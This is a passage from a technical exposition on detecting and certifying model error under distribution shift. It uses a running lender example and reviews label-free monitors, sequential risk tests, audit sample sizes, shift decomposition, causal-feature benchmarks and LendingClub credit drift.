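When the form has forty fields, a lender has to replace counting with a classifier that separates source from target inputs. Afrin and Shihab trained such classifiers on questions from eight language tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and coding. The median classifier ranked target questions above source questions every time, so the word counts it used had no usable overlap. The effective sample size suggested the opposite, at 23.9 out of 24, because the capped weights were nearly equal. A lender should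 therefore check both the effective sample size and how well the classifier separates the populations.

Region C's low-income share of 90% exceeds the 75% maximum that label shift allows, but the lender estimated that maximum from only 400 defaulters. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true maximum at no more than 81.1% with 95% confidence, so the lender can still reject label shift in Region C.

More fields on the application form make the test of label shift stricter, because the default rate remains the only unknown. In Region B, the 60% low-income share fixes that rate at 52%. Low-income home owners made up 32.5% of the lender's defaulters and 23.1% of its repayers, so label shift predicts that they make up 28% of Region B's applicants. A share of 35% would refute label shift, but a share of 28% would not confirm it, because covariate shift restricts only the outcomes and is compatible with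 any mix of applicants.

The table sorts the assumptions of the first four views by whether applications can refute or confirm them.

| Assumption about the target | Can applications refute it? | Can applications confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, with no weight above a cap | Yes | Yes, if the inputs form a few large groups |
| Label shift | Sometimes | No |
| Covariate shift | No | No |
| A feature set stays invariant | No | No |
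| The Hellinger distance is within a chosen radius | Yes, if the inputs alone differ by more | No |
| The odds change by at most a factor of Γ | No | No |
| The true labels are no worse than the critic | No | No |

Afrin and Shihab also tested corrections that matched the shift and corrections that did not. They studied language models that judge other models' answers and give a probability that each answer is correct. They used these judgements to build artificial shifts of known types, then measured the average squared error of the recalibrated probabilities. Under a strong covariate shift, estimated weights reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as exact weights did. Under label shift, a correction based on unlabelled cases reduced it from 0.233 to 0.214. When only the outcome probabilities changed, reweighting left the error at about 0.31. On real changes of task, the label-shift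 correction made the probabilities worse than the judges' original ones in 49% of cases.

### Monitors that work without outcomes

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that tries to raise an alarm only when a shift harms the model. It works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a distribution over class scores instead of a single set of scores. Its average prediction serves as the model.
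2. Draw many batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, generate several random versions of the predictions and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model.
3. Do the same for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if its rate reaches the top share α of the recorded ones.

If nothing has changed, the new batch is like the recorded ones, so the false-alarm rate is about α. D3M provably detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

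Nguyen, Shui and colleagues set α to 10% and tested three shifts known to reduce accuracy. With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift 69% of the time for heart patients at different hospitals, 74% for a re-collected set of everyday photographs and 99% for tissue slides from other hospitals. With batches of ten, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart results varied widely between runs, and they acknowledge that D3M is noisier than its competitors and needs careful tuning. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where accuracy had barely changed.

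A simple version of this monitor for the lender would draw each random prediction from the model's own probabilities. It would mark 30% of low-income applicants and 10% of high-income applicants as defaulters, and each mark would disagree with the model's prediction of repayment. The average disagreement rate is therefore 20% at home and 22% in Region B. The Region B rate is the same whether 22% or 52% of borrowers there default, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases.

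A newer monitor, CALD, is designed for tabular foundation models. These networks are trained on millions of synthetic datasets and can then make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes how CALD briefly adjusts the network's final layers to predict the known outcomes of some source cases correctly and to give different predictions from its original ones on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the source, these two goals conflict and the error on the source cases stays high. If the batch looks different, the network can meet both goals, and the unusually low source error triggers the alarm.

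CALD's false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of source batches used for comparison. With α at 5% and 50 batches, the limit is 7.0%. This guarantee applies when the new inputs come from the source population and the user has fixed all settings in advance. The main experiments did not meet the second condition, because the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew to be shifted. A fixed rate gave similar average results. The theorem on detecting harmful shifts requires an extreme shift, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it.

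CALD was tested with two foundation models on 14 datasets, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, CALD raised an alarm at least 99% of the time with the better of the two models. It did worse on harmless shifts. On a credit default dataset where accuracy fell by 2.8 points, it raised an alarm for every batch with one model and for 24% of batches with the other. On a bank marketing dataset, it raised false alarms at least 98% of the time with both models.

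Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues explain that this problem is hard to fix because the change in accuracy depends on how many more or fewer cases fall where the model makes mistakes, while CALD reacts to changes anywhere in the inputs. They state that CALD does not cover pure label shift or changes in the outcome probabilities. The false-alarm guarantee also has little value for a lender entering Region B, because the lender already knows that applicants there differ from those at home.

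### Tracking risk as outcomes arrive

With outcomes, a monitor can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare an upper limit on source risk with a lower limit on target risk, which they update as new outcomes arrive. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U_S + ε,

where U_S is the upper limit for the source, L_t the lower limit after t target outcomes, and ε the rise in risk that the user tolerates. The lower limit must hold at every t simultaneously, and the loss must have a known maximum. If the risk never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ, which the user chooses. This holds for any kind of shift, including a gradual one, provided the outcomes are independent.

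Ordinary tests lack this protection. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate per batch, run on a fresh batch every week for a year, has a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose the lender tolerates a rise of five percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Its 2,000 loans give U_S = 23.0%, so the alarm sounds when L_t exceeds 28.0%. A simple way to construct L_t is to apply Hoeffding's inequality after every loan and divide the permitted failure probability among the checks. If 52% of borrowers default, L_t passes 28.0% after about 120 loans. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter limits, which raise the alarm sooner. If 22% default, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long the lender keeps checking.

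In one experiment, they distorted handwritten digits by blurring them, moving them sideways or adding zigzag lines. Moving the digits is arguably the mildest change to the human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier.

Later work tries to rely less on outcomes or to raise the alarm sooner. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) seeks the same control of false alarms from inputs alone, but any test that uses only inputs must behave the same way in both versions of Region B. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the Podkopaev and Ramdas test as its benchmark and aims to detect harmful shifts faster.

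Even with outcomes, small changes are slow to detect. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that sort users' requests by intent and decline to answer when unsure. The target was at least 90% correct among the answers given. The study first changed the mix of classes by raising the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. It then turned some confident correct answers into errors, which changed outcomes without changing inputs.

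| Shift | Response | Correct answers | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Exact reweighting | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no intent | Estimated reweighting | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift of 5% | New labels from the target | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift of 10% | New labels from the target | No certificate | 0% |

Without correction, only 75.3% of answers were correct after the class mix changed, short of the 90% goal. Exact reweighting fixed this, but the classifiers then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights they answered more, but accuracy fell short of the goal. Reweighting could not correct for the conditional shifts because it relies on changes in the inputs, and there were none.

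Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of requests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. The lender would face a similar difficulty, because distinguishing a default rate of 22.5% from one of 20%, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 2,900 outcomes from randomly chosen cases. If the lender labelled 5% of cases, the model would decide 58,000 before the lender had enough outcomes.

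### How many outcomes would settle Region B?

The difference between 22% and 52% is much easier to detect. Suppose the lender makes 29 loans to randomly chosen applicants in Region B and concludes that the rate is 52% if 11 or more default. If the true rate is 22%, the binomial distribution gives a 3.8% chance of 11 or more defaults. If it is 52%, there is a 4.4% chance of fewer than 11. With any smaller sample, at least one of these errors has a probability above 5%. A million more applications without loan outcomes could not distinguish the two rates.

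This test only chooses between two candidates, and a true rate of 35% could produce either answer. For a certificate, the lender needs an upper limit that holds whatever the true rate is. Suppose it loses money if more than 30% of loans default, as in the third view. With 95% confidence, it can certify a default rate of at most 30% if the number of defaults E among n random loans satisfies

P( Bin(n, 0.30) ≤ E ) ≤ 0.05,

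where Bin(n, 0.30) is the number of defaults that a 30% rate would produce. With 200 loans, this allows up to 48 defaults. Priye and colleagues point out that the same distribution also gives the chance of obtaining a certificate before anyone collects the data. If the true rate is 22%, the chance of 48 or fewer defaults is 78%.

| Question | Random outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Is the default rate 22% or 52%? | 29 |
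| Is it at most 30%, when it is really 22%? | About 200 |
| Is it at most 30%, when it is really 28%? | About 3,200 |

The last two rows assume 95% confidence and about an 80% chance of success. The number of labelled cases needed depends mainly on how close the true error rate is to the permitted rate, and certifying several groups separately raises the number needed for each. In an example from Priye and colleagues, the permitted rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%. Certifying one group takes 179 labelled cases, while certifying fifty takes 450 per group. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

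Imperfect automatic labels can sometimes replace some of the true labels in an audit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies how testers can bound the chance that an AI system fails in a way they have not yet seen. One method for combining automatic labels with true ones needed 896 true labels on average, compared with 3,045 using true labels alone. Another method needed 3,297, more than using true labels alone.

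An audit requires fewer statistical assumptions than the other four views, but it takes time and money. The 29 loans would produce about 15 defaults if the default rate is 52%, and the outcomes might take years to arrive, while applicants could change in the meantime. This lender approves everyone, so its ordinary loans provide a random sample. A lender that rejects some applicants must also decide which hidden outcomes are worth paying to observe.

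### What to do with a small audit sample

A few target outcomes can also improve the model's uncertainty estimates. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) splits a small labelled target sample into two parts and uses the first to train an *audit model*, which estimates the probability that the original model is right about each case. When there are only two possible outcomes, this also gives the probability of each outcome. If the original model predicts repayment and the audit model gives it a 35% chance of being right, the estimated default probability is 65%.

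The second part of the sample sets the threshold for the prediction sets. Because these cases come from the target population, the sets contain the true outcome at the chosen rate in that population, no matter what the shift is or how poor the audit model is. For a 90% guarantee, nine cases are enough to give a finite threshold, although so few usually produce large sets.

In Region B under label shift, the original model is correct for 35% of low-income applicants and 67.5% of high-income ones. A well-trained audit model would learn these rates and so recover the true default rates of 65% and 32.5%.

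The guarantee is an average over applicants and over possible audit samples, so it could hold even if the sets fail for one group. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population. Its sets could reach the 90% target while missing the true outcome for everyone else. A second version of the method therefore gives separate guarantees for cases that the audit model rates as more and less reliable. The audit model may put some cases in the wrong group, and the guarantee for the truly more and less reliable cases weakens as these errors increase.

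An audit can also try to prove that a model has failed. Afrin and Shihab use the fact that calibration error is at least the difference between the average predicted probability and the actual outcome rate. If the lender predicts an average default rate of 22% in Region B but 52% of borrowers default, the calibration error is at least 30 points. Their *certificate of transfer failure* uses this difference to calculate a lower limit on the calibration error, with an allowance for sampling noise. A user rejects the predictions if the limit exceeds a tolerance, but a low limit does not mean that the predictions are good.

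The certificate was valid in all the simulations but rarely useful. With a tolerance of 10 points, it detected none of the harmful cases with 256 labels and 12.8% of them with 1,024. Much of this weakness arises because the limit starts from the gap between source and target accuracy, then subtracts two further differences and six margins for sampling error. The lender could instead compare predictions with outcomes in Region B directly. If 52% of borrowers defaulted, 38 loans would be enough to prove a calibration error above 10 points using Hoeffding's inequality.

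Afrin and Shihab found a better use for small samples. They used 16 target labels to fit a single number for each judge, which made all of that judge's probabilities either more extreme or less extreme. The adjusted probabilities were worse than the originals in 9% of cases. The same adjustment fitted to source labels was worse in 13%, and a two-number version fitted to source labels was worse in 34%.

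## Which kinds of shift occur in real tabular data

The first four views assume that different things stay the same when a model moves to a new population. Researchers can rarely tell from unlabelled inputs which assumption is right, but they can check later, once the outcomes are known. Several groups have done this with tabular data such as census records and hospital files, which resemble loan applications more closely than photographs do. In most cases where accuracy fell a lot, the main reason was conditional shift, meaning that people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of each outcome in the new population than in the old one.

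### Dividing a rise in risk between inputs and outcomes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in a model's risk into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to conditional shift. Conditional shift is measurable only for kinds of case that occur in both populations. They therefore define a *shared* mix of inputs, Q, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

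Q(x) ∝ P_S(x) · P_T(x) / ( P_S(x) + P_T(x) ).

Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the model's average loss on source and target cases with inputs x. Then

R_T − R_S = ( E_Q[r_S] − E_S[r_S] ) + E_Q[ r_T − r_S ] + ( E_T[r_T] − E_Q[r_T] ).

The middle term compares the two populations on the same mix of inputs, so it measures conditional shift. The first and last terms change only the mix of inputs, from source to shared and from shared to target. With samples of equal size, the calculation has four steps:

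1. Train a classifier on the pooled inputs to estimate π(x), the probability that a case with inputs x came from the target.
2. Weight each source case by π(x) and each target case by 1 − π(x), so that both samples have the shared mix.
3. Compute the model's average loss on each sample, with and without the weights.
4. Subtract these four averages from one another in the order of the formula.

Suppose the lender has opened in Region B and 52% of its borrowers have defaulted, the rate that label shift implied. The shared mix is 55.1% low-income.

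| Default rates from | Mix of applicants from | Overall default rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 20.0% | |
| Home | Shared | 21.0% | +1.0 |
| Region B | Shared | 50.4% | +29.4 |
| Region B | Region B | 52.0% | +1.6 |

Conditional shift accounts for 29.4 of the 32 points, or 92%. Under covariate shift, 22% would have defaulted, and changed inputs would account for the whole 2-point rise.

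This split counts label shift as conditional shift, because label shift changes the default rate within each income band. A high conditional share is therefore evidence against covariate shift but not against label shift. Cai and colleagues also describe a version that conditions on the outcome instead of the inputs, which can diagnose label shift. That version would not help this lender, because a model that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong exactly when a borrower defaults. It would therefore attribute any rise in risk to the mix of outcomes.

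Each term suggests a different remedy. For example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the first term accounts for most of the drop, Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, and reweighting the West Virginia records may help. If the middle term dominates, the developer needs either Maryland outcomes or additional inputs. If the last term is large, Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia, and the developer needs to collect their outcomes. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two input terms, the first and last, is somewhat arbitrary. Computing all three terms requires outcomes from the target population, so developers can use them to explain a failure but not to certify a model in advance.

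### How often conditional shift explains the fall

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this split to five datasets built from US census records and traffic measurements. It examined 169 pairs of source and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction says conditional shift was the main reason in a lower share of pairs, 80%. The table shows seven comparisons. Its last column measures how closely target accuracy followed source accuracy across thousands of model configurations, with 1 meaning a perfect straight line.

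| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | Fit between source and target accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
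| Public health coverage | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Conditional shift dominated every move between places. It mattered much less in the one comparison over time. The researchers constructed the age shift themselves because they had found no natural shift between places that mainly changed the inputs. They also picked the targets in the table to cover a wide range of conditional shifts, so the seven rows are not a random sample. None of the five datasets is about lending.

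The choice of populations also affects the answer. Liu and colleagues took several tabular datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare how well models perform for different demographic groups. In each dataset, they trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They compared the model's error on the smallest group with the lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve there, and found little difference. The lender's model would do badly on this measure in Region B under label shift, because it errs on 52% of loans, while predicting default only for the low-income band would err on 34%. A benchmark made only of demographic groups can therefore make conditional shift look rarer than it is between places.

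Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs explain much of the conditional shift. Their income model was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When they added a field for the ability to speak English, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The field removed about four fifths of the gap between the two places but raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so a developer with only Californian data would probably have left it out. Adding this field made the link between inputs and income more stable, whereas the second view is that developers should drop unstable fields. But the researchers had outcomes from Puerto Rico when they chose the field, and they describe the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

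### Causal features against all features

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner et al., 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with its own shift, from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation. The credit task is to predict who will repay a home-equity line of credit, and its two populations are split by an outside estimate of applicants' risk. If a model used that estimate as an input, the populations would not overlap on it, so reweighting could not work.

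Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used the other 14 tasks and added two, on poverty and the use of medical care. They tested whether models restricted to the causes of an outcome perform better in new populations, as the second view would lead one to hope. Drawing on published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs for each task:

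- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them.
- *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones, along with those whose effect is plausible but uncertain or may run in both directions.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

In the task of predicting diabetes, education and former smoking counted as causal features. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can increase weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes makes it more likely. Often only a few features counted as causal, such as 4 of 23 for predicting income and 5 of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital.

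For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, selected the best by their accuracy on source data, and tested them in both populations. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, allowing for sampling error. The models with arguably causal features came second, and those with only causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less from source to target with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model using them predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with causal features came close to predicting the same outcome for everyone in seven of the 16 tasks.

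Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them. This was true even though anti-causal features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and did extremely badly in the target in two of the five tasks.

Methods that learn stable features from data did not change the result. In the eight tasks with enough source populations, none of five such methods, including invariant risk minimization, beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often does better in such comparisons: the available sources usually do not determine the invariant set of features, and a model restricted to that set may predict poorly even when researchers know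 it.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they repeated the tests after removing or adding one feature at a time, and with 500 random subsets of features per task. The only subsets that did better than the full set came from a task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets left out the skill each question tested, which clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right.

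Their explanation is that if populations differ only in how common each kind of case is, and every kind occurs in all of them, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is covariate shift with overlap. But a classifier can also remain the best one through a large conditional shift, so the result is compatible with the finding that conditional shift is common. If default rates in Region B rose from 30% to 45% in the low-income band and from 10% to 20% in the high-income band, predicting repayment for everyone would still be the most accurate rule, but its error would rise from 22% to 35%. The 16 tasks are therefore better evidence about which model to use than about what error to expect from it.

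### Were the shifts too small, or the features wrong?

Nastl and Hardt argue that the assumptions behind the theory of invariant features are unlikely to hold in such data, though they do not dispute the theory itself. In their simulations, causal features gave the best target accuracy only after a strong shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) had already found the same pattern with artificial shifts in medical data. Methods designed for new populations gained significantly only when the unstable link was extreme and then reversed, and even then they performed poorly.

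Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply directly to Nastl and Hardt with a simulation in which

Y = a·x + s·(b · r) + noise.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s sets the strength and direction of their link to the outcome. A linear model trained on all features with s = 1 did better than one trained on only x when s stayed at 1, but worse when s changed to −1.

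Suppose the noise has variance 1, and b · r has mean zero, has variance V and is unrelated to x. The squared error in the target is then 1 + (1 − s)²V with all features and 1 + s²V with x alone. These are equal at s = ½, so dropping the other features improves accuracy only if their link to the outcome loses more than half its strength. A lender that expects moderate changes should keep the extra fields if it wants the lowest likely error. If s could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the upper limit on the error would be 1 + 4V with all features but only 1 + V with x alone.

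Machlanski and colleagues also question the choice of features. In the three tasks with the widest gaps in accuracy, many of the features whose links to the outcome changed most had been labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. Many other features had stable links, so it is unsurprising that using them helped. The researchers infer that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables affected both the features and the outcome. Another possibility is that the links between individual causes and the outcome changed while the distribution of the outcome given all the causes together stayed the same. Under any of these explanations, a lender that asks experts what causes default may not end up with stable fields.

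On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the source are also more accurate in the target, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pattern arises because the benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test, in which a shortcut learned from the source becomes harmful. Machlanski and colleagues point out stable non-causal features, which suggest that this broader criticism applies to at least some of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. It applies less well to the moves between places in the table above, where source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy.

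Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of target cases for which accuracy on the line breaks down. A search for exceptions is likely to find some, so the groups' coherence matters more than their existence.

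Comparing average accuracy also leaves the second view's main claim untested. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that an invariant set of features is the best choice in the worst case, and the 16 targets may not include anything close to the worst case. Even if the tasks were a random sample of shifts, causal features could lose on all 16 and still, at 95% confidence, be better in up to 17% of shifts. The size of the fall in accuracy doesn't test invariance either. If income is perfectly invariant, the lender's error still rises from 20% at home to 28% in Region C, because the mix of applicants changes. Nastl and Hardt's comparison was not designed to test invariance directly. A direct test would compute an upper limit on target error from source outcomes, using weights based on the causal features, and count how often the actual error exceeded it.

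### What remains of each view's assumption

Covariate shift is more plausible when a lender's applicants change within the same region than when the lender enters a new one, which is where a certificate matters most. Changed inputs explained only about one point of the 10.3-point fall in performance from California to Puerto Rico, so reweighting Californian outcomes would have predicted a fall of only about one point. Label shift remains possible in either case, because the studies did not separate it from other conditional shifts.

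The second view needs evidence that the chosen fields are stable, and a causal story is not enough. Repeated tests across a lender's own regions would be better evidence, though not proof. Restricting the fields can also leave a model that does little more than predict the most common outcome. Its certificate may still be valid, but the certified error may be too high to be useful.

Frequent conditional shift makes small limits on the shift harder to justify, though it does not refute the third view. The Hellinger formula covers the rise in error from 18.3% to 28.6% between California and Puerto Rico only if the squared distance is at least 0.0075, which is more than the 0.005 that the lender measured from Region B's income mix. Comparing many past pairs of populations could give a realistic range of distances or values of Γ, provided the shift to the lender's next region resembles the shifts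 between those pairs.

Methods based on a model's own predictions have had their best tabular results under milder shifts. Białek and colleagues tested PAPE mainly on later census data from the same states, and in the one comparison over time in the table above, it was mostly the inputs that changed. Moving to another state or country is a harder test, because conditional shift dominated in those comparisons.

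For audits, Liu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of labelled target data can help a lot, and they propose a way to decide where to collect it. After reweighting both samples to the shared mix, they fit one model to source outcomes and another to target outcomes, then use a short decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differ most. Between California and Puerto Rico, the predictions differed most for college-educated people in business, management and education jobs. Extra labels from such a group can help retrain a model, but a certificate for the whole region still requires outcomes from a random sample of all applicants, or from a sample in which the lender knows each applicant's chance of selection.

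## Credit: outcomes hidden by past lending decisions and by time

Lenders lack some outcomes even for their own applicants. A new loan's outcome stays unknown for months or years, and the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. By the time outcomes arrive, changes in the economy or the lender's terms may have altered the relationship between application data and default. A lender may therefore have no labelled sample that represents current applicants.

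### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 three-year loans to low-income applicants, of whom 300, or 30%, will eventually default. After a year, 150 have defaulted, 250 have repaid early and 600 are still paying. If the lender counts only loans that have defaulted or been repaid, it calculates a default rate of 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. If it also counts everyone still paying as a good borrower, it calculates 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

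Counting defaults over a shorter window gives results sooner but measures a different outcome. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and counted defaults within five months. Only 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted that early, which is a poor guide to how many would default later.

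The main public credit datasets long omitted the date of each loan, so researchers could hardly study change over time. Qian and colleagues point out that this changed when LendingClub, an American online lender, released dated records. They also warn that studies mixing loans from different periods can use later loans to predict earlier ones, and so report inflated accuracy.

### What the population stability index measures

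Because outcomes arrive so late, lenders often monitor applications instead. A common tool is the *population stability index*, which sorts applicants into bands, usually by credit score, and compares the share in each band with the share when the lender built the model:

PSI = Σ (t_i − s_i) · ln( t_i / s_i ),

where s_i is the old share in band i and t_i the new one. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means a stable population and a value above 0.25 a major change.

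With the two income bands, Region B's index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.04, which counts as stable under the rule. The formula contains no outcomes, so the index is the same whether 22% or 52% of borrowers default, and it could be zero in a region where everyone defaults.

A high value is no more informative about error. The index is 0.88 both in Region C, where 90% of applicants have low incomes, and in a region where 10% do. If each income band keeps its old default rate, 28% of borrowers default in Region C and 12% in the other region.

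The index does imply a limit on the default rate if the lender assumes that the rate within each band stays constant. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of applicants that would have to change bands is at most half the square root of the index. For Region B that share is at most 10.1%, so the default rate could not exceed 30.1%. But a lender who makes this assumption can calculate the 22% directly, without the index.

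### Nine years of LendingClub loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of keeping a credit model up to date. Their data contain 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, of which 20% defaulted. They trained a ten-input model on the loans issued before 2010, then tested it separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

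The table gives averages over those nine years. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, counting improvements as well as declines.

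| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update only when monitors call for it | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly retraining ranked borrowers best. Part of its advantage may come from having more training data rather than from adapting to shift, because LendingClub was small before 2010 and the model that was never updated had far fewer loans to learn from. Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it vary more, since each correction relied on a single year of data.

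Rahman and Tabassum favour the last policy, which acts only when the inputs have changed enough. After a moderate change, it recalibrates the model only if the calibration error is already high. After a large change, it always retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if the old one had been performing badly. The policy's lead in volatility is weak evidence, because the 95% intervals for all four policies overlap and the researchers chose the monitor's thresholds using results from the same nine years. They obtained the intervals by resampling years, which scrambles their order, so the interval for the model that was never updated, 0.033 to 0.078, does not contain that model's measured volatility of 0.032.

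The policy's stated cost of 12 units is also unclear. Retraining costs 5 units and recalibration 1, so the policy's one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. Initial training might account for the other 5, but the cost given for the model that was never updated doesn't include initial training.

For a real lender, the main difficulty is the delay before loan outcomes are known. The retrained model for 2015 learned from loans issued from 2012 to 2014, but LendingClub's loans run for three or five years, so many of those outcomes were still unknown when 2015 began. The benefit of yearly retraining in the table is therefore larger than a lender could have achieved at the time.

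### Separating ranking, calibration and conditional change

A model can rank borrowers as well as before while its probabilities become badly wrong. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, designed five checks to tell such cases apart:

1. Measure how well the old model ranks and predicts on the new loans.
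2. Train a second model on new loans, and see how much better it ranks other new loans than the old model does.
3. Shift all of the old model's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale, so that their average matches the new default rate, and see how much calibration error remains.
4. Compare each input's individual link to default in the old and new data.
5. Alter some labels deliberately, and see whether the checks notice.

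The researchers fixed the thresholds and the rules for interpreting them before looking at the results. For example, if the constant shift repairs most of the calibration error, they treat this as a sign that the default rate has changed and suggest testing a usable recalibration before retraining. If much error remains and the second model ranks far better, they suggest retraining. All of these checks need new outcomes, so the protocol can explain a change afterwards but cannot certify a model in advance.

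They trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on loans from 2016, of which 23.3% did. AUC did not fall for any of them, and models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. The 2013 models' calibration error, however, was 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points, and the constant shift cut it to 0.5 to 2.9 points.

Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor, as label shift does. A rise from 15.6% to 23.3% would correspond to a factor of 1.64. In the lender example, that factor would raise the default rate from 30% to 41.3% in the low-income band and from 10% to 15.4% in the high-income band. The low-income band would still be riskier, so the ranking would not change. But the overall default rate at home would rise from 20% to 28.4%, above the lender's certified limit of 22.7%.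 A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that covariate shift holds.

The higher default rate in 2016 may be partly an artefact of late outcomes. The dataset leaves out loans that were still open when LendingClub compiled it, and it does not record the compilation date or how long each loan ran. As with the lender's finished loans, this could make recent borrowers look riskier than they are. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell a real change in borrowers from this kind of selection.

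The checks also cannot rule out smaller changes in the relationship between inputs and default. Altering 4.6% of the labels produced no clear response, and altering 9.2% produced a clear signal in only one of the three kinds of model.

### Reject inference and unrecorded information

In the example so far, the lender approved every applicant. Suppose instead that its 2,000 loans came from 3,000 applications at home. It approved all 1,000 high-income applicants but only 1,000 of the 2,000 low-income ones. It wants to know what share of all 3,000 applicants would have defaulted if approved. This is a *selective labels* problem, because the lender's past decisions determined which outcomes it can see.

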